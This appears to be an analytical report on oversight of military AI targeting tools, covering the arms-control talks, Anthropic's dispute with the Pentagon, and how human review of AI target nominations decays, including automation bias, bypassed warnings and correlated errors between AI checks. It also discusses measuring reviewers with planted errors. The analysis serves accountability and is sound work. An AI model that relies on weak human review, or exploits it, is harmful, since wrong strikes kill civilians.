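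According to ABC News, Russia and the United States want fewer restrictions on developing autonomous weapons. Both governments have argued over the years that existing law is sufficient. There is also a serious military argument for autonomy, which even Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts. A weapon may have to operate alone when an enemy jams its communications. The group adds that a mistake is most dangerous then, because nobody can call the weapon back.

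Decision support falls outside these talks because, as Blanchard and Bruun explain, the mandate covers only lethal autonomous weapons. They warn that a decision-support system can become an autonomous weapon in practice if its operator passively approves whatever it recommends. But a state could easily deny that its operators do this, and the records that would prove otherwise are usually secret.

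A UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025 led to informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026 about military AI in general, including decision support. These were not treaty negotiations.

The ICRC warned states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the week of the November conference, to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Three days after the conference, Mirjana Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, told the UN Security Council that "no weapon, technology or method of war" should put the fighting beyond human control. This wording is broad enough to include decision support. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the ICRC is concerned that such software may weaken people's ability to make the judgments about context and values that the law requires.

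Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states can guarantee meaningful human control, suitable data and outputs that people can explain and trace. It argues that speed, opaque software and automation bias can lead people to approve attacks without really judging them. The word "basis" could weaken the proposal, because the Israeli military already maintains that neither Gospel nor Lavender may be the sole basis for a target, so it could claim to comply without changing anything. A strict reading would prevent this, but would also stop uses of AI that might make targeting more accurate.

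Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for states.

| Option | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons | Diplomats can use a decade of expertise on human control | The talks would cover only the systems most like weapons, or become too broad to be useful |
| Start a separate process | Diplomats can address distinct problems, such as over-reliance and surveillance data | It takes time and money, and may produce rules that conflict with those for autonomous weapons |
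| Take no specific approach | States stay flexible and can discuss military AI as a whole | The results will probably be too general to reduce particular risks |

They think the evidence could justify any of the three options, but recommend that states consider a dedicated process. The November outcome makes the first less attractive. The talks have struggled to agree on a fairly narrow class of weapons, and adding software that many armies already use would give more governments a reason to block a deal.

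### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Some of the most concrete limits on military AI in 2026 came from a company's contract. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, in Arms Control Today, reports that the Pentagon adopted a policy in January requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed two safeguards, one against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and one against using them for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk. Arms Control Today calls the Pentagon's coercive actions against such a prominent American technology firm unprecedented. Anthropic sued the Trump administration in March.

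Both sides had a reasonable argument about who should set the limits. An elected government answers for how its forces fight, and a supplier that can forbid a lawful operation has a power that voters never gave it. But a use can be lawful even if the model is bad at it, and the supplier may know more than the government about the model's weaknesses.

The dispute wasn't about using Claude to support decisions about targets. American forces reportedly used Claude through Maven in the war on Iran during the dispute. Shoker and Dorsey criticise the "red lines" of leading AI companies as a very low bar, because they focus on extreme cases and leave out the tools that help people choose targets today. They add that companies can gain a reputation for responsibility from such narrow limits. Anthropic's refusal also hurt the company, so reputation alone is a poor explanation for it, but Shoker and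 Dorsey are right about what the limits omit.

A ban on fully autonomous weapons also depends on what counts as human involvement. If a commander approves a list of targets without opening any of the files, a human has formally made the decision, and the supplier may never learn how little the commander checked.

Shoker and Dorsey describe a similar gap in the companies' own safety tests. The tests that determine whether a language model is safe enough to sell don't cover military decision support or the law of armed conflict, they write. They also criticise bills such as one in Illinois that requires companies to evaluate "catastrophic risks", because such frameworks have historically prioritised cyber misuse and weapons of mass destruction over decision support. A company whose model passes all the usual tests can therefore sell it to an army without knowing how often it drops an important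 caveat from an intelligence report.

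## How can human control be kept up during a long campaign?

An armed force can start a war with careful reviewers and a sound procedure and lose both within six months. The war on Iran began in February 2026, and O'Connor reports that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in late November. There is no public data on whether American review of targets got better or worse over those months. The reasons to expect a decline come partly from other military work and partly from civilian research.

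### Why would control fade?

The evidence on fatigue comes from military work other than targeting. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the Navy's poor management of fatigue contributed to the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS Fitzgerald, which killed seven sailors. Staff who review targets also work nights and long shifts, but there seems to be no public measurement of how many more mistakes they miss when tired.

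Attention can fade within a single shift. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed submarines. He had people watch a moving pointer for two hours and report when it occasionally made a double-length jump. They noticed fewer jumps after the first half hour. Reading target files is more varied than watching a pointer, so reviewers' attention may fade more slowly.

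People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered images for tools missed 7 per cent of them when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. This was a civilian experiment, but it suggests that as software improves, reviewers may miss a larger share of its mistakes because the mistakes are rarer, as well as because they trust the software more.

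Loss of skill takes longer. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, experienced doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them. The military evidence is Jack Shanahan's remark, relayed by The Decoder, that targeting skills declined over two decades while American forces concentrated on counterterrorism. AI didn't cause that decline, but the decline shows that an army can lose targeting skills by not practising them.

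The evidence on pressure for output comes directly from military targeting. Soldiers in Gaza said that superiors demanded more targets, that a threshold fell when there were too few, and that the corroboration needed for Lavender's predictions was reduced. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that armed forces are using these systems mainly "to maximize operational efficiency", which he described as generating as many potential high-value targets as possible.

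Pressure can ease as a campaign goes on. The strike on the Minab school came on the first day of the war, after commanders had reportedly bypassed warnings to get the target list ready. The number of new targets per day then fell, so people reviewing planned targets may have had more time in the fifth week than in the first.

Central Command's civilian-harm team had also shrunk from ten people to one before the war. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal warning that human review of lethal decisions was underfunded. Nobody has measured how this affected review over time, but a one-person team has no replacement when that person is exhausted.

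Software updates can undo what reviewers have learned about a system's weaknesses. In civilian experiments in 2019, Bansal and colleagues found that an update that made an AI more accurate could still make its users perform worse, because the updated AI made mistakes where they had learned to trust it. Maven has changed a great deal during the war, and GZERO Media reports that it now takes in more than 179 data feeds. No public evidence links an update to a wrong strike.

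### What could an army do about it?

**An army could limit the number of nominations each reviewer handles in a day.** American rules for laboratories that screen for cervical cancer let a technician examine at most 100 slides by eye in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. Targeting software could similarly close a reviewer's queue at a daily limit. The army would need to test how many nominations reviewers can handle before they start to miss more errors, and then hire more reviewers or accept fewer targets. No military is known to have used such a limit in targeting. Commanders would probably exempt dynamic targets, where the time pressure is greatest.

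**Target data should have a maximum age.** The Pentagon's target-development software already warned users about old intelligence, but they could proceed anyway. A strict limit would remove a target from the list until somebody had checked again what the place was used for. The New Arab reports that analysts were unable to update all the information before the attack on Iran, so a limit would have left the commander with fewer targets at the start. If 300 of 1,000 targets were too old and staff could recheck only 100 of them in time, the commander would have to start with 800. The limit should vary by type of target, because a runway changes less than a workshop. Commanders may need to make exceptions, but they should have to sign for each target separately.

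**A second person should review targets independently.** The British breast screening programme has two readers examine each mammogram. In targeting, the second reviewer should not see the first one's decision or the software's score, and should use different sources where possible. Because this roughly doubles the work, an army might do it only for buildings near homes, targets supported by a single source and a random sample of the rest. The closest American equivalent is vetting by intelligence agencies, which is optional.

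An independent reviewer also needs to be able to start work without permission from the command under review. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the Defense Intelligence Agency examined the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites without an express request from Central Command, because it assumed this was its job. It did not do the same after Minab, perhaps partly because its director was dismissed after the 2025 assessment.

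After each update, engineers could run the new version on several hundred old files with known answers and list every case where the result changed. An update might correct 40 mistakes but introduce 15 others, which reviewers need to know about. CSET, the research centre that published *Beyond Targeting*, also recommends that operational feedback reach the software engineers.

Retesting delays urgent fixes, and in war that delay can be deadly. In February 1991, a Patriot battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for about 100 hours, and the timing error that had built up made it look for an incoming Scud missile in the wrong place. The missile killed 28 American soldiers. Corrected software arrived the next day. A sensible compromise would be to install an urgent fix at once, with extra human review until the tests are finished.

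**Logs should be usable.** Aircraft have carried flight recorders for decades, and Maven reportedly makes each step traceable. Storing the records takes far less work than reading them, and reviewers who fear blame may keep a file open just to look careful. Secrecy can also make good records useless. Cohen's sources said Central Command and the Pentagon were restricting even basic planning details that the services used to share. One source complained that the services could no longer "cover each other's weaknesses".

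**Somebody should have the authority to pause strikes.** The US military has used pauses before, as when the Navy ordered a fleet-wide operational pause after its collisions in 2017. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* argues that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A serious objection to stopping every strike is that it gives the enemy time to move or fire. But after Minab, Central Command could have paused only strikes on planned targets with similarly old records, while still attacking launchers that a drone was watching. The person with this authority should work outside the command that runs the campaign, because otherwise pausing may damage their career.

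### Would reviewers catch a planted mistake?

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* similarly argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. An army can test this by planting false target nominations among the real ones and counting how many the analysts reject.

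Suppose software makes 10,000 nominations in a month and 5 per cent of them, or 500, are wrong. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors, 200 get through, compared with 50 if they catch 90 per cent. Better reviewing would prevent 150 wrong approvals without any improvement in the software. But the army can't tell from its ordinary records what share of the errors its reviewers catch, because nobody has identified the ones that got through.

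If it plants 100 errors and reviewers catch 60, the true catch rate is probably between 50 and 70 per cent. The margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.10, or 10 percentage points

A test with 100 planted errors is precise enough to distinguish a catch rate of 60 per cent from one of 90. It is less useful for detecting a gradual decline, since a fall from 60 to 50 per cent between two monthly tests could easily be due to chance. With 400 planted errors, the margin of error shrinks to about 5 percentage points. At ten minutes per file, reviewers need about 17 hours to check 100 planted files and about 67 hours to check 400.

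Airports already do something similar with X-ray machines that can insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags and then notify the screener that it was a test. This measures screeners' performance and gives them more to find, which may help with the problem of rare errors. If only 50 of 10,000 real nominations were wrong, planting 100 false ones would triple the number of errors in the queue. There seems to be no public record of an army doing this with target nominations.

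The planted errors have to resemble real ones. For example, a furniture workshop nominated on the basis of a two-year-old report of drone parts would test whether reviewers look at dates. An obvious error, such as a hospital labelled as a tank factory, would test very little. Past mistakes such as Minab are a good source of cases. Reviewers should also receive valid nominations with some odd details, because otherwise they could do well by rejecting anything unusual.

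The danger is that somebody attacks a planted target. The test files should therefore exist only in the review queue, with no connection to the software that sends orders, and someone outside the review team should check every approved list against the planted files. If an army can't guarantee this separation, it should run the test on a copy of the system, even though reviewers will then know it is an exercise and probably take more care.

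### What does a low rejection rate mean?

A low rejection rate can't prove that reviewers approve everything, as critics may conclude, or that the software is good, as a supplier may conclude. The table shows three invented cases, each with 10,000 nominations and a 3 per cent rejection rate.

| Case | Wrong nominations | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
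| Good software, careful reviewers | 100 | 90 | 210 | 10 |
| Average software, average reviewers | 500 | 300 | 0 | 200 |
| Poor software, careless reviewers | 2,000 | 300 | 0 | 1,700 |

A change in the rate is just as hard to interpret. If it falls from 3 per cent to 1.5 per cent in the average case, the software may be making half as many errors, 250, with reviewers still catching 60 per cent of them and missing 100. Or the software may be making as many errors as before, with tired reviewers catching only 30 per cent of them and missing 350. The rate also depends on where in the process someone measures it, because a commander who receives a carefully checked list should have little to reject.

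Planting errors makes it possible to estimate from the rejection rate how many real errors reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers reject 300 real nominations, a later check confirms that all 300 were wrong, and the reviewers caught 60 per cent of the errors planted to test them. The software then made about 500 errors (300 / 0.6), and reviewers missed about 200. Allowing for the test's margin of error, they missed between roughly 130 and 300. This estimate works only if the planted errors were about as hard to spot as the real ones.

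### What did Central Command change after Minab?

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to the fullest public account, The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (22 September 2026). Besides re-examining intelligence and flagging inconsistencies, the article says, the software can now help analysts work out whether a building is used for military or civilian purposes. The article is a secondhand summary that credits Bloomberg for some of its facts, and its list of changes probably comes from Bloomberg's reporting too.

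Central Command also added more publicly available information to show civilian activity around possible targets. It strengthened the procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

These changes fit what reportedly went wrong, since checking public sources or properly refreshing the target record should have revealed the school. But the account doesn't specify how old a record may now be, or whether a commander can still bypass a warning. If commanders can dismiss the new flags as easily as they reportedly dismissed the old alerts, the improvement may be small. Nobody has published a test of how many outdated records the new functions find, or how many false alarms they raise.

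Pentagon officials say that Maven doesn't select or remove targets by itself. A flag therefore helps only if a person acts on it. Maven also can't correct the military's official intelligence database, so a person has to fix each wrong entry. The Decoder reports that the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in this infrastructure in 2020.

### Does a second AI check fail independently of the first?

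If two checks each miss 40 per cent of errors, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4). In the example with 500 errors, 80 would get through, instead of 200 with one check. More would get through if both checks tend to miss the same errors.

Suppose 300 of the 500 errors are misread images and 200 come from outdated records. A reviewer with the usual file catches 90 per cent of the misread images but only 15 per cent of the outdated records, or 300 errors in all. A second reviewer with the same file and the same abilities catches about 53 of the remaining 200. Almost 150 get through, nearly twice as many as in the simple calculation, and nearly all of them come from outdated records. If the second reviewer instead had a new photograph and a current business directory, and caught 60 per cent of both types, 80 would get through.

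The same applies if the second reviewer is a program. Darapaneni and colleagues use the term "cross-layer cascade" for a failure that starts in one layer of a system and spreads through the others. If Maven's new function used only the official database, it would repeat the database's mistakes. The added open-source intelligence is probably the most valuable part of the change, because it gives the software a way to detect those mistakes.

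A second AI model used as a check may repeat the first one's mistakes even if it uses different data, because AI models tend to make similar errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had made them. These were civilian tests, but they suggest that buying the second check from another supplier would not make it independent.

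How many errors a check catches also depends on when it runs. Albergotti describes software that compares satellite images only after a reviewer notices something odd. Running it on every target would catch more of what reviewers overlook but also raise more false alarms.

Reviewers may also take less care once they know that software is checking the intelligence, as some Central Command staff reportedly did before the strike on the school. If the new check catches half of the 500 errors before human review and reviewers still catch 60 per cent of the rest, 100 get through. If reviewers take less care and catch only 20 per cent of the rest, 200 get through, the same number as without the new check.

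Central Command could measure this with the same planted errors by recording which ones the software missed and which the reviewers missed. If each missed 40 out of 100 and their misses were independent, about 16 errors would get past both. If 35 got past both, the software would add very little, and those 35 files would show what kind of information both checks lacked.
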